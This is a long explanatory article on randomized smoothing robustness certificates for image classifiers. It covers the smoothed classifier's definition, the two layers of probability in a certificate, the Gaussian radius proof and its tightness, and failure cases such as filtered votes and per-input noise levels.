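# The two layers of probability in randomized smoothing robustness certificates

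## What is a smoothed classifier, and where does probability enter its certificate?

Randomized smoothing is a method for making a classifier provably resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one class from a fixed list. The method starts with any classifier, usually a neural network, and builds a second one that returns whichever class the first returns most often when random noise is added to the input. For many inputs, one can compute a radius and prove that no change smaller than this radius alters the second classifier's answer. The proof usually comes with a figure such as "99.9 percent confidence". This figure describes confidence in a computer estimate of how often the first classifier returns that class under noise, not the chance that the second classifier withstands an attack. If the estimate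 is sound, every change smaller than the radius is certain to leave the second classifier's answer the same.

### Attacks, defences and certificates

An ordinary neural network can classify natural images accurately and still fail on altered images that look the same to a person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker can alter, often imperceptibly, so that the model assigns them to a class the attacker chooses. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car recognize it as a yield sign.

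To prove anything about such changes one has to measure them. A computer stores a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, which we can scale to run from 0 to 1. The adversary's perturbation, written δ, is a second list of the same length, added to the first. Its Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

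*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates how large a perturbation of length 1.0 is. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, such a perturbation could change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. The sticker on the stop sign changes many pixels by a lot, so it would be far longer, and a guarantee for short perturbations does not cover it.

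Most defences against adversarial examples are empirical. The developer trains the network to resist known attacks, typically by adding adversarial examples to the training data, and then reports how well it performs under attack. As Cohen and colleagues point out, this shows at most that a specific attack found no harmful perturbation. A better attack may later find one, as has happened many times. NIST's examples include ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner bypassed and thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

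A robustness certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one input x, that the classifier returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ shorter than some radius R. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe certificates as sound but not complete, so an input without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, stresses that smoothing can guarantee only that the output is unchanging, not that it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign, a certificate shows that it makes the same mistake throughout the ball of radius R around that input.

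Proving this directly for a large neural network is very hard. When Cohen and colleagues published their paper, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, and looser methods had not scaled to networks suitable for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by certifying a different classifier.

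### The smoothed classifier

Call the original network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, has this definition:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here ε is the smoothing noise, which adds an independent Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each coordinate of the input. For each class c, f has some probability of returning c on a noisy copy of x. The argmax picks the class with the highest probability. We call this highest value the top-class probability and write it as p_A.

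The definition places no restrictions on f, which can be a network of any size or design, or not a network at all. The only new quantity is σ, which the designer fixes in advance for all inputs. Choosing σ involves a tradeoff between accuracy and the radius that can be certified. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of images at σ = 0.25, 57 percent at σ = 0.50 and 44 percent at σ = 1.00. But at σ = 1.00 they could certify correct answers out to a radius of 3.0 for 12 percent of images, and no smaller σ they tried did better at that radius.

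The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, even though its definition contains a P. Each class's probability at a given input is a fixed number, just as the average roll of a fair die is 3.5, and g returns the class with the highest probability. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, state that taking the expectation under noise yields a deterministic function where one might have expected a stochastic model. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, also describe the smoothed classifier as deterministic.

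For example, suppose the input is a single number, and f returns class B for numbers between 0.10 and 0.12 and for numbers from 1 upwards, and class A everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, we can work out g by hand from a table of the normal distribution. The probability of A is about 0.96 at x = 0 and still about 0.95 at x = 0.11, because most noisy copies land outside the narrow interval around 0.11. So g returns A at both points, even though f returns A at the first and B at the second. This calculation uses no random sampling, so anyone who repeats it gets the same answer.

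The hand calculation works because the inputs that f assigns to A form two simple intervals. For an image network, the corresponding region lies in a space of 150,528 dimensions and has no description that anyone could integrate over. As Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *RRISE*, p_A then has no closed form. The value of g at a given image is like the exact share of left-handed people in a country, in that it is definite but we can only learn about it by sampling.

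### Two layers of probability

Monte Carlo sampling means drawing noise from the same Gaussian many times, running f on each noisy copy of the input, and counting how often f predicts each class. The counts differ a little from one run to the next, so probability enters a second time, in a different role.

| | Smoothing noise | Monte Carlo sampling |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The Gaussian ε in the definition of g | The particular noisy copies that the computer draws, and hence the count for each class |
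| What the randomness is for | It defines g and makes the class probabilities change slowly as the input moves | It gives an estimate of p_A, which nobody can compute exactly |
| Does it remain in the final claim? | No. Only σ remains, as a factor in the radius | Yes, as the failure probability α |
| Who controls it | The defender fixes σ; the adversary may know it | The defender sets the number of draws and α, and draws fresh noise for each query; the adversary cannot foresee the draws |

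The last row reflects the usual assumptions about the attacker, which Zargarbashi and colleagues state. The attacker may know the whole model, including its parameters, but does not run it, and must choose the perturbation before the noise for that query is drawn. The guarantee therefore does not depend on keeping f or σ secret.

This separation dates from the start of the method. Lecuyer and colleagues described their robustness test as exact, with no failure probability, when it uses the true expected scores. They attributed all of the failure probability to the Monte Carlo estimate and noted that more draws can make that probability arbitrarily small. With infinitely many samples, the right-hand column of the table would disappear and the confidence would rise to 100 percent, but g would still be the same function, defined with the same amount of noise.

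### A worked example

Suppose CERTIFY, the certification procedure, makes 100,000 noisy copies of an image with noise level σ = 0.5, and the base classifier f labels 99,000 of them "stop sign". With an allowed failure probability of α = 0.001, CERTIFY returns "stop sign" and a certified radius of about 1.145. These five numbers belong to different layers, so they have to be interpreted separately.

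The standard deviation σ = 0.5 is part of the definition of g, so a different σ would give a different smoothed classifier, with its own answers and radii. Over 150,528 coordinates, noise with this standard deviation has a typical length of about 194, roughly 170 times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues offer the intuition that the large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

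The number of copies, 100,000, measures only computational effort. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes this number, together with α = 0.001, as standard practice. On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used in 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture with this many copies took 110 seconds.

The count of 99,000 is random: a second run on the same image would typically give about thirty votes more or fewer, even though g and p_A are unchanged. The observed share of 0.99 is therefore only an estimate of p_A, so CERTIFY replaces it with a lower confidence bound of about 0.989.

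The 0.99 describes how f behaves under random noise of length 194 or so. It is not the classifier's chance of surviving an attack, and the 1,000 noisy copies that f labels differently are not successful attacks. The adversary attacks g, which returns "stop sign" for this image whether the top-class probability is 0.99 or 0.70. A higher probability gives a larger radius because it can fall further before another class takes the lead.

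The α = 0.001 is an upper limit on the probability, over the random draws, that the procedure issues a false certificate, and the "99.9 percent" is 1 − α. In Voráček's account, the failure is that the samples overrepresent the leading class by chance, and the procedure overestimates p_A. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which applies smoothing to perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for recognizing copies of an image), likewise states that its bound holds with probability at least 1 − α "over the certification samples".

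The radius of 1.145 is σ times the 0.989 quantile of the standard normal distribution. No perturbation of Euclidean length below 1.145 can change g's output for this image. A perturbation of about that length could shift a hundred of the image's 150,528 numbers by 29 brightness steps each, or all of them by about three quarters of a step. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.163. The certified radius is smaller, by less than 0.02, because p_A is known only from samples.

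Written out, the claim has two parts:

- For every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < 1.145, g(x + δ) = "stop sign".
- The procedure that produced this statement issues a false one with probability at most 0.001.

The first part involves no probability and is true only if it holds for every such perturbation. The second part is about the procedure. If the votes had been split more evenly, CERTIFY might have abstained instead of issuing a certificate. A deployed system also has to estimate g by sampling, so its answers are random even though g is deterministic.

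### Origins

Researchers had already tried classifying noisy copies of an input as a defence, but Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee in 2018. They used differential privacy, a theory of how to randomize computations on a database so that altering one record can shift the distribution of results only slightly. If the image is the database and its pixels are the records, the same mathematics limits how far a small perturbation can shift a network's average scores. Their system, PixelDP, gave the first certified bounds for a network of ImageNet size. Later that year, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a larger radius using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both results were loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the formula could show. In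 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight radius for Gaussian noise and perturbations measured by Euclidean length, and named the method randomized smoothing. Their radius is much larger than Lecuyer's and moderately larger than Li's, and no larger one can be proved from the class probabilities at x alone. They used it to certify correct answers for 49 percent of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. In 2026, Rose and Oprea still called randomized smoothing the most popular certified defence.

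## How does Gaussian noise yield a guarantee for every small perturbation?

Assume for now that we know the top-class probability p_A exactly, so we need no sampling and no confidence level. We then only have to ask how far the input can move before the fixed function g returns a different class. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the move is short enough, the old and new clouds overlap so much that a base classifier that returns "stop sign" on nearly all of the old cloud must still return it on most of the new one. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues gives a distance within which g's class cannot change.

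### The formula for the radius

The formula uses the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from this distribution falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. The inverse function, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the corresponding z, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.290.

Let A be the class that f returns most often on noisy copies of x, with probability p_A, and let p_B be the highest probability of any other class. If p_A is greater than p_B, then g(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

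R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

When there are only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula shrinks to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The short formula is also valid for a thousand classes, as long as p_A exceeds one half. It assumes that the runner-up gets all the probability that A leaves over, which is the most it could get. This assumption sometimes makes the radius noticeably smaller. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.989 and p_B = 0.001, the long formula gives 1.345 and the short one 1.145. With the same σ, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.30, the long formula gives a radius of about 0.10, while the short one certifies no radius. Cohen and colleagues still use the short formula in CERTIFY because they observed that the probability missing from the top class typically goes to a single runner-up. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) add in *Tight Certificates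 of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* that the long formula is statistically hard to use when the probability of every class has to be estimated from samples.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which may even be random itself. This generality is useful because nobody knows which regularity assumptions a modern network satisfies. Any two networks with the same p_A and p_B at x get the same radius, so the radius has to hold for the least favourable classifier with those probabilities. The proof consists of finding that classifier.

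### The proof for two classes

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the perturbation δ is fixed. By definition, g returns A at x + δ if f returns A on more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. But we only know that f returns A with probability p_A on noisy copies of x.

We begin by comparing the two clouds. Both are Gaussian with the same σ, one with its centre at x and the other with its centre at x + δ. Any particular noisy image z could have come from either, though usually not with the same probability density. Dividing the two densities gives

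(density of z around x + δ) / (density of z around x) = exp( (2‖δ‖t − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² )

where t is how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio grows with t and depends on nothing else about z. For an image of 150,528 numbers, the other 150,527 directions have dropped out, and we have a problem in one dimension.

An imagined opponent may design f freely, as long as f returns A with probability exactly p_A around x. With p_A = 0.989, the opponent can assign class B to a set of images that makes up 1.1 percent of the first cloud, and wants this set to make up as much of the second cloud as possible. The opponent should therefore choose the regions with the highest ratio of probability around x + δ to probability around x, which are those with the largest t, until they make up 1.1 percent of the first cloud. Lee and colleagues solve the problem with this kind of greedy procedure. *Certified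 Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) formulates it as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the goods that are worth most per kilogram.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, the greedy classifier gives A the fewest votes at x + δ of any classifier with the same p_A. The greedy classifier returns B for every image beyond some cutoff in t and A for the rest. Any other classifier with the same p_A must return A on some region beyond the cutoff and B on some region before it, and these two regions must be equally probable around x. Images beyond the cutoff have the higher density ratio, so around x + δ the region switched to A is more probable than the region switched to B. The other classifier therefore gives A more votes at x + δ than the greedy one does.

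The worst-case classifier therefore divides the space in two by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It returns A when t ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and B otherwise. Mathematicians call each of the two parts a half-space. Around x, t has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so the probability of A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) = p_A, as the condition demands. Around x + δ, t has the same standard deviation but mean ‖δ‖, and the probability of A is

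Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

No base classifier with this p_A can give A a smaller share of the votes at x + δ, so this share is a lower bound for the real f. The bound exceeds one half when the expression inside the outer Φ is positive, which gives the short formula ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

For more than two classes, applying the same argument to the runner-up shows that its probability at x + δ is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Class A is guaranteed to stay ahead as long as its lower limit is above this upper limit, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the long formula. Cohen et al. point to a more general result that Levine et al. and Salman et al. published later in 2019. In their version, a perturbation δ can change the score Φ⁻¹(p) of a vote share p by at most ‖δ‖/σ.

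### The guaranteed vote share at each distance

Take the stop sign again, with σ = 0.5, and suppose that p_A is exactly 0.989. The formula gives the smallest vote share that "stop sign" can have after a perturbation of a given length:

| Length of the perturbation | Length divided by σ | Guaranteed vote share for "stop sign" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 90.2% |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 61.4% |
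| 1.1 | 2.2 | 53.6% |
| 1.145 | 2.29 | 50.0% |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 45.6% |

The guaranteed share falls steeply as the perturbation grows, but g returns only the winning class, so its output stays the same as long as "stop sign" keeps the majority. The guaranteed share reaches one half at length R = 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145, so the guarantee covers every perturbation shorter than that.

The second column also shows the limits of the idea that the noise "drowns out" the perturbation. The noise has a length of about 194, but nearly all of it is perpendicular to δ. In the direction of δ its standard deviation is only 0.5, so at the edge of the certified ball the perturbation is more than twice as large as the typical noise in that direction. A perturbation of length 1.0 already raises the opponent's share of the copies from 1.1 percent to 38.6 percent.

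A threshold of one half is right for certifying that the winning class stays the same. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* certifies "Unsafe" verdicts on inputs that combine images and text, and requires only that the smoothed score stay above a much smaller threshold τ. For Gaussian noise, the last step of the proof then gives R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)), where p is the score at x. With p = 0.989 and τ = 0.1, the radius is 1.79. This larger radius requires the system to treat an input as unsafe on as little as a tenth of the vote.

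### No exceptional fraction

The proof assumed nothing about δ except its length, so the conclusion holds for every perturbation shorter than R, whatever its direction and however carefully someone chose it. Park and colleagues stress that the source of the perturbation makes no difference either. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe smoothing as converting probabilistic class separation under noise into a deterministic guarantee over a ball.

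When p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier gives every image within 1.163 of x the same label as x. The 99 percent is the share of noisy copies of x that f assigns to the top class, and the copies it labels differently lie far outside this ball. A guarantee that covered only 99 percent of the ball would be of little use, because an adversary searches for harmful perturbations instead of picking them at random, and 1 percent of a ball in 150,528 dimensions is an enormous number of images.

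No perturbation shorter than R changes the prediction of the exact g, so an attacker who tries a billion of them will fail every time.

For a fixed σ, the top-class probability p_A determines the radius of the ball. With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.60 gives a radius of 0.127, 0.90 gives 0.641, 0.99 gives 1.163 and 0.999 gives 1.545. The guarantee is equally strict inside all four balls. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the radius grows nonlinearly towards infinity as p_A approaches 1. Gaussian noise can reach every part of the space, so p_A can equal 1 only if f returns A almost everywhere, and then no perturbation of any length can change g's output.

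### Why a ball, and why the image size does not appear

A Gaussian with the same σ in every coordinate is the same in all directions, so the overlap between the two clouds depends only on the length of δ, and the certified region is a ball. Other noise gives other shapes. Lee and colleagues work out the case of uniform noise, which adds to each coordinate a random number between −γ and γ. If we measure a perturbation by the sum of its absolute changes, the radius is γ(2p − 1), where p is the leading class's vote share. Even a unanimous vote then certifies a radius of no more than γ, because the noise never changes a coordinate by more than γ.

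The formula for R does not depend on the number of pixels, so a radius of 1 allows less change per pixel in a large image than in a small one. Cohen and colleagues argue that large images also tolerate more noise, and they prove a version of this. Suppose we have a smoothed classifier for images of 112 by 112 pixels. For images of 224 by 224, we double σ and use a new base classifier that averages each two by two block of pixels and then applies the old base classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the old base classifier receives the same kind of noisy images as before. The vote shares are unchanged and σ has doubled, so R doubles too. Enlarging a perturbation of the small image by copying each pixel into a two by two block also doubles its length, so the larger radius covers the same visible changes as the old one.

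### Tightness

Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues shows that no proof can certify a radius larger than R from the same vote shares. For every perturbation δ longer than R, some base classifier has exactly these values of p_A and p_B, but its smoothed version returns a different class at x + δ. In the two-class case, the half-space classifier from the proof is an example. At length 1.2 in the table, "stop sign" gets only 45.6 percent of the vote, so g changes its answer. Someone who knows only σ and the two class probabilities cannot rule out that f is this classifier, so no valid certificate based on those values alone can include a perturbation of length 1.2.

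In this sense, Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball and no larger region containing it. Lee and colleagues note that the short formula is tight for two classes but only a sufficient condition for three or more, because it ignores how the remaining votes are divided.

The radius is exact for a two-class linear classifier, whose boundary is already flat. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing does not change such a classifier, so g = f. If x lies at distance D from the boundary, then p_A = Φ(D/σ), and the formula gives R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D. The noise level cancels. A perturbation just longer than R that points straight at the boundary always changes the prediction.

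### Slack

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so g may remain robust far beyond R. The example from the previous section shows a small gap between R and the distance at which g switches class. The input was a single number, σ was 0.5, and f returned class B between 0.10 and 0.12 and from 1 upwards. At x = 0, p_A is about 0.962, which gives a radius of 0.885. But g does not switch to B until x reaches about 0.996, and it never switches to the left of 0.

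Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap between the certified radius and the distance over which g's prediction actually holds can be arbitrarily large. Let σ = 1 and let f return class B for numbers between −0.613 and 0.613, and class A for all others. At x = 0, class B has about 46 percent of the vote and A has 54 percent, so the certified radius is only 0.1. Yet g returns A everywhere, because the B votes all come from an interval centred on 0, and moving x in either direction makes that interval less probable. The formula uses only the vote share at x, so its radius must hold even if the 46 percent lies entirely on one side of x, where a short move towards it would give B the majority.

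*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) studies how far the usual certificate falls short of the "perfect certificate", the best bound possible with full knowledge of f. The paper attributes the gap to the curvature of the decision boundary, which cannot be determined from a single vote share. For cone-shaped boundaries, it proves that the gap widens as the cone gets sharper. In the extreme case, as the number of dimensions grows, the usual certificate guarantees a vote share near 0 when the true share is near 1. The proof uses noise drawn uniformly from a ball, which has a hard edge, so the size of the gap may differ for Gaussian noise.

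They also tested trained networks for this problem. If the usual certificate were the best possible at some image, slightly wider noise would have to lower the vote share there. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, slightly wider noise raised the share for nearly half of the correctly classified images. For at least those images, a better certificate exists for the same smoothed classifier.

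To get a larger radius, one must therefore learn or assume more about f. Ettedgui and colleagues measure the votes under several noise distributions and prove that this can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to the perfect one. The smoothed classifier stays the same, so its accuracy does not change. However, the number of distributions in their general proof grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes the method impractical for images unless one knows more about the boundary. Lee and colleagues improve the guarantee for decision trees, whose structure is simple enough to exploit. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* assumes a local Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly the network's output can change near the input, and derives a refined radius from it. But Cohen and colleagues consider the exact local limit intractable to compute for general networks.

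### An attack beyond the radius

Cohen and colleagues tested how much slack there is in practice by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. Because g is an average over noise, at each step they drew several noisy copies of the perturbed image and calculated which small change would most increase the base network's average error on them. They made that change and, if the perturbation was now longer than allowed, scaled it back to the limit. They did this for images that the classifier got right and for which CERTIFY had returned a radius R.

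The attack succeeded for 17 percent of the images when perturbations could be as large as 1.5R, and for 53 percent when they could be as large as 2R. All of these successful perturbations were outside the guarantee. For about half of the images, the true robust radius is less than twice the certified one, so the formula does not greatly underestimate robustness there. For the other 47 percent, g may be robust beyond 2R, or a stronger attack might have succeeded. A small part of the gap between the certified and true radii comes from CERTIFY's conservative estimate of p_A.

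If every base classifier behaved like the half-space in the proof, an ideal attack would have succeeded on every image at 1.5R. The actual attack failed on 83 percent of them, which suggests that real networks are often more robust than the worst case.

### When the system discards some of the noisy copies

The proof compares the probability of one fixed set of images, those that f assigns to A, under two Gaussians. It fails if the votes are counted among only some of the noisy copies. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines systems that count votes this way. Such a system might keep only the copies that satisfy some physical constraint, or only those on which the network is confident. The adversary's perturbations are not restricted in this way.

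If a system discards nine out of ten copies and 90 percent of the rest vote for A, the probability that a copy survives and votes for A is only 0.09. The Gaussian argument bounds this probability. The reported 0.90 is this probability divided by the survival rate, which can change as the input moves.

Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The filter keeps only numbers below −1, which f assigns to class 0, and numbers above 1, which f assigns to class 1. At x = −0.1, class 0 wins 57.6 percent of the surviving votes, and putting this share into the usual formula gives a radius of 0.191. By symmetry, however, the winner changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away, so the supposed certificate covers inputs that get a different answer.

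Whether this can happen depends on the shape of the set of copies that the filter keeps. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the usual formula remains valid when applied to the shares among surviving copies. The box of all images whose values lie between 0 and 1 is convex, but the two separate pieces in the example do not form a convex set. Khilji and colleagues prove that, for filters in general, the surviving shares and σ alone do not guarantee any positive radius, however large the majority.

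The same failure occurs in AuditVotes, a published system that keeps a noisy copy only if the network gives its top class a score above 0.9. Tests on a preselected group of 128 images confirmed 12 cases in which a perturbation shorter than the computed radius changed the filtered classifier's answer. Counting the discarded copies in the total fixes the problem. The long formula then applies to the probability that a copy survives the filter and votes for a given class, and in the example on the line it gives exactly 0.1. With this correction, the share of CIFAR-10 test images with a correct label and a radius above 0.5 falls from 60 percent to 32 percent. The share is 39 percent for ordinary smoothing with the same network and no filter.

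## Does the certificate say anything about the base network?

No, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. The proof in the previous section used only how often the base classifier f returns each class on noisy copies of x, not what f returns at x itself. So f may give a different answer from g at x, throughout the certified ball, or on every image in a test set.

### Changing f without changing g

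Suppose someone computes certificates for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and then edits f to return a wrong class on only those images. The accuracy of f on the test set drops to zero. But Gaussian noise has a continuous distribution, so the probability that a noisy copy exactly matches one of the 10,000 images is zero. The vote shares therefore don't change, and neither do the answers of g or the certified radii.

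The same edit can cover whole balls as well as isolated points. Let f return a wrong class everywhere within 0.5 of each test image. With σ = 0.25, the probability that a noisy copy of an image lands within 0.5 of the original is less than 1 in 10^3,700, and the copy is no more likely to land that close to any other test image. So f can be wrong throughout a certified ball of radius 0.5 around every one of the 10,000 test images, while the vote shares change by far too little for sampling to detect.

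One can check a similar two-dimensional case by hand. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, use a base classifier f that returns class 1 on the disc of radius 1 centered at the origin and class 0 elsewhere. With σ = 2, only about 12 percent of the noisy copies of the origin land in the disc, so g returns class 0 at the origin, with a certified radius of about 2.37. The certified ball contains the entire disc, so f and g disagree throughout the disc.

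### Where the votes come from

The squared length of the noise is a sum of independent squares, one per coordinate, each with an average of σ². The length is therefore close to σ√d in d dimensions. For σ = 0.25, this is about 14 on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 numbers, and about 97 on ImageNet. The length varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.18 in both cases. Almost all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie between 13 and 15 away from it.

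None of the 100,000 noisy copies of x that CERTIFY draws will fall inside a certified ball of radius 0.5. They lie in a thin shell around x whose radius is about 28 times the ball's, or 194 times on ImageNet. Their votes still determine what g predicts inside the ball, because the shells around x and x + δ overlap. But x + δ itself is a single point in the region where no copies fall, so the votes don't determine what f predicts there.

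A developer who certifies g but then runs f once on the clean image has no certificate for that prediction. f may have an adversarial example only 0.01 away from an image for which g has a certified radius of 0.5. To keep the guarantee, the deployed system must take a vote over f's predictions on noisy copies of the image, as g does.

### The linear exception

If the base classifier f is a two-class linear classifier, a certificate for g is also a certificate for f, because smoothing leaves f unchanged (Proposition 3 of Cohen and colleagues). Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and returns one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding Gaussian noise ε to the input changes the score to w·x + b + w·ε, which is a Gaussian random number centred on the clean score. A Gaussian is positive more than half the time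 exactly when its centre is positive, so the majority vote always agrees with the answer on the clean input.

The guarantee carries over to f here because we know that f is linear, which rules out edits like those above. We could not infer linearity from the vote shares alone. The result also requires that there be only two classes. With three linear scores, one class may occupy a narrow wedge between the other two. Near the tip of the wedge, most noisy copies fall outside it, and g returns a different class from f.

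Deep networks have curved boundaries, so they have many such places. Some networks are exactly linear within a small region around each input, but noise of length 14 moves the input out of that region. Súkeník and colleagues trained a small network on points in the plane, with one class confined to a narrow sector. As σ grew, g assigned less of the plane to this class, and almost none at σ = 4.

The same shrinkage can affect some classes of photographs more than others. Súkeník and colleagues cite measurements by Mohapatra and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy on cats fell from 67 percent at σ = 0.12 to 22 percent at σ = 1, while accuracy on ships was still 68 percent at σ = 1. Mohapatra and colleagues' explanation is that more of the cat images lie in bounded, convex regions, which smoothing shrinks, and more of the ship images lie in regions that expand.

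### What smoothing costs in accuracy

The radius formula is valid for any f, but the radii are small or nonexistent if f assigns noisy copies of an image to many different classes. Cohen and colleagues point out that at moderately high σ, natural images and their noisy versions barely overlap, so a network trained only on clean images has had no training on the inputs on which g depends. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compares networks trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and finds that certified accuracy is much lower without it. The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images while keeping their labels. Lin and colleagues object that this makes training require more computation, can lower accuracy on clean images, and prevents developers from certifying a finished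 network without retraining it.

In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed placing a denoiser in front of the finished network instead. The denoiser and the network together form a new base classifier, so the theorem applies to the pair unchanged. Carlini and colleagues later used diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise. The model estimates the noise as ε̂, and the classifier receives x + ε − ε̂.

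The denoiser's estimate is never perfect. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, added noise to 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed it, and found that the denoised images differed more from the originals as σ grew. The classifier therefore has to work on images unlike its training data. To address this, they search for noise that makes the denoiser's error mislead the classifier most, then train the classifier further on the resulting images.

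Even with these methods, g is usually less accurate than a good network on clean images. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT-large, a strong pretrained image classifier, correctly classifies 88.6 percent of ImageNet validation images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a BEiT classifier with 305 million parameters applied after a diffusion denoiser, without training either further. The table compares these with the 2019 results and those of Hedayatnia and colleagues.

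| Smoothed ImageNet classifier | Correct at σ = 0.50 | Correct at σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019): network trained on noisy images | 57% | 44% |
| Sun and colleagues (2025): ready-made denoiser and classifier | 74.4% | 56.0% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025): denoiser, with the classifier trained further | 79% | 68% |

The figures in the last row come from only 100 images, so each could be off by eight or nine points, and the three rows use different networks. Still, certified accuracy has improved greatly since 2019, rising from 49 to 74 percent at radius 0.5 and from 12 to 29 percent at radius 3.0. The comparison with BEiT-large's 88.6 percent suggests that smoothing still lowers accuracy by about 14 points at σ = 0.50 and by more than 30 at σ = 1.00.

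Part of this loss comes from the sampling procedure, not g. Súkeník and colleagues broke down the results of the evaluation that Cohen and colleagues use. At σ = 0.12, CERTIFY returned the right class for 81 percent of the inputs and a wrong one for 15 percent, and abstained on 4 percent. At σ = 1.00, it returned the right class for 47 percent and a wrong one for 24 percent, and abstained on 29 percent. With the short formula, CERTIFY abstains whenever it cannot show that the leading class has more than half the votes, even if that class is well ahead of every other.

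### A noise level for each input

Some images tolerate a lot of noise and others very little, so in 2020 and 2021 several groups chose σ separately for each test image. They searched for the σ that gave the largest radius and reported that radius.

Each noise level σ defines a different smoothed classifier, g_σ. If the system picks σ = 0.5 at x, the usual formula proves that g_0.5 returns the same class throughout the ball around x. But at x + δ the system may pick σ = 0.25 and return the answer of g_0.25, which the proof does not cover. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) states that the predictions at x and x + δ must come from the same smoothed classifier with the same noise distribution.

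Súkeník and colleagues use their disc to show that the failure does occur. At the point (50, 0), the radius keeps growing as σ increases, so the search moves towards a large σ. With σ = 20, for example, g returns class 0 with a radius of about 77, and the origin lies well inside that ball. At the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to smaller values, where g returns class 1. The certificate for g_20 is true, since g_20 does return class 0 at the origin, but the combined system returns class 1 there.

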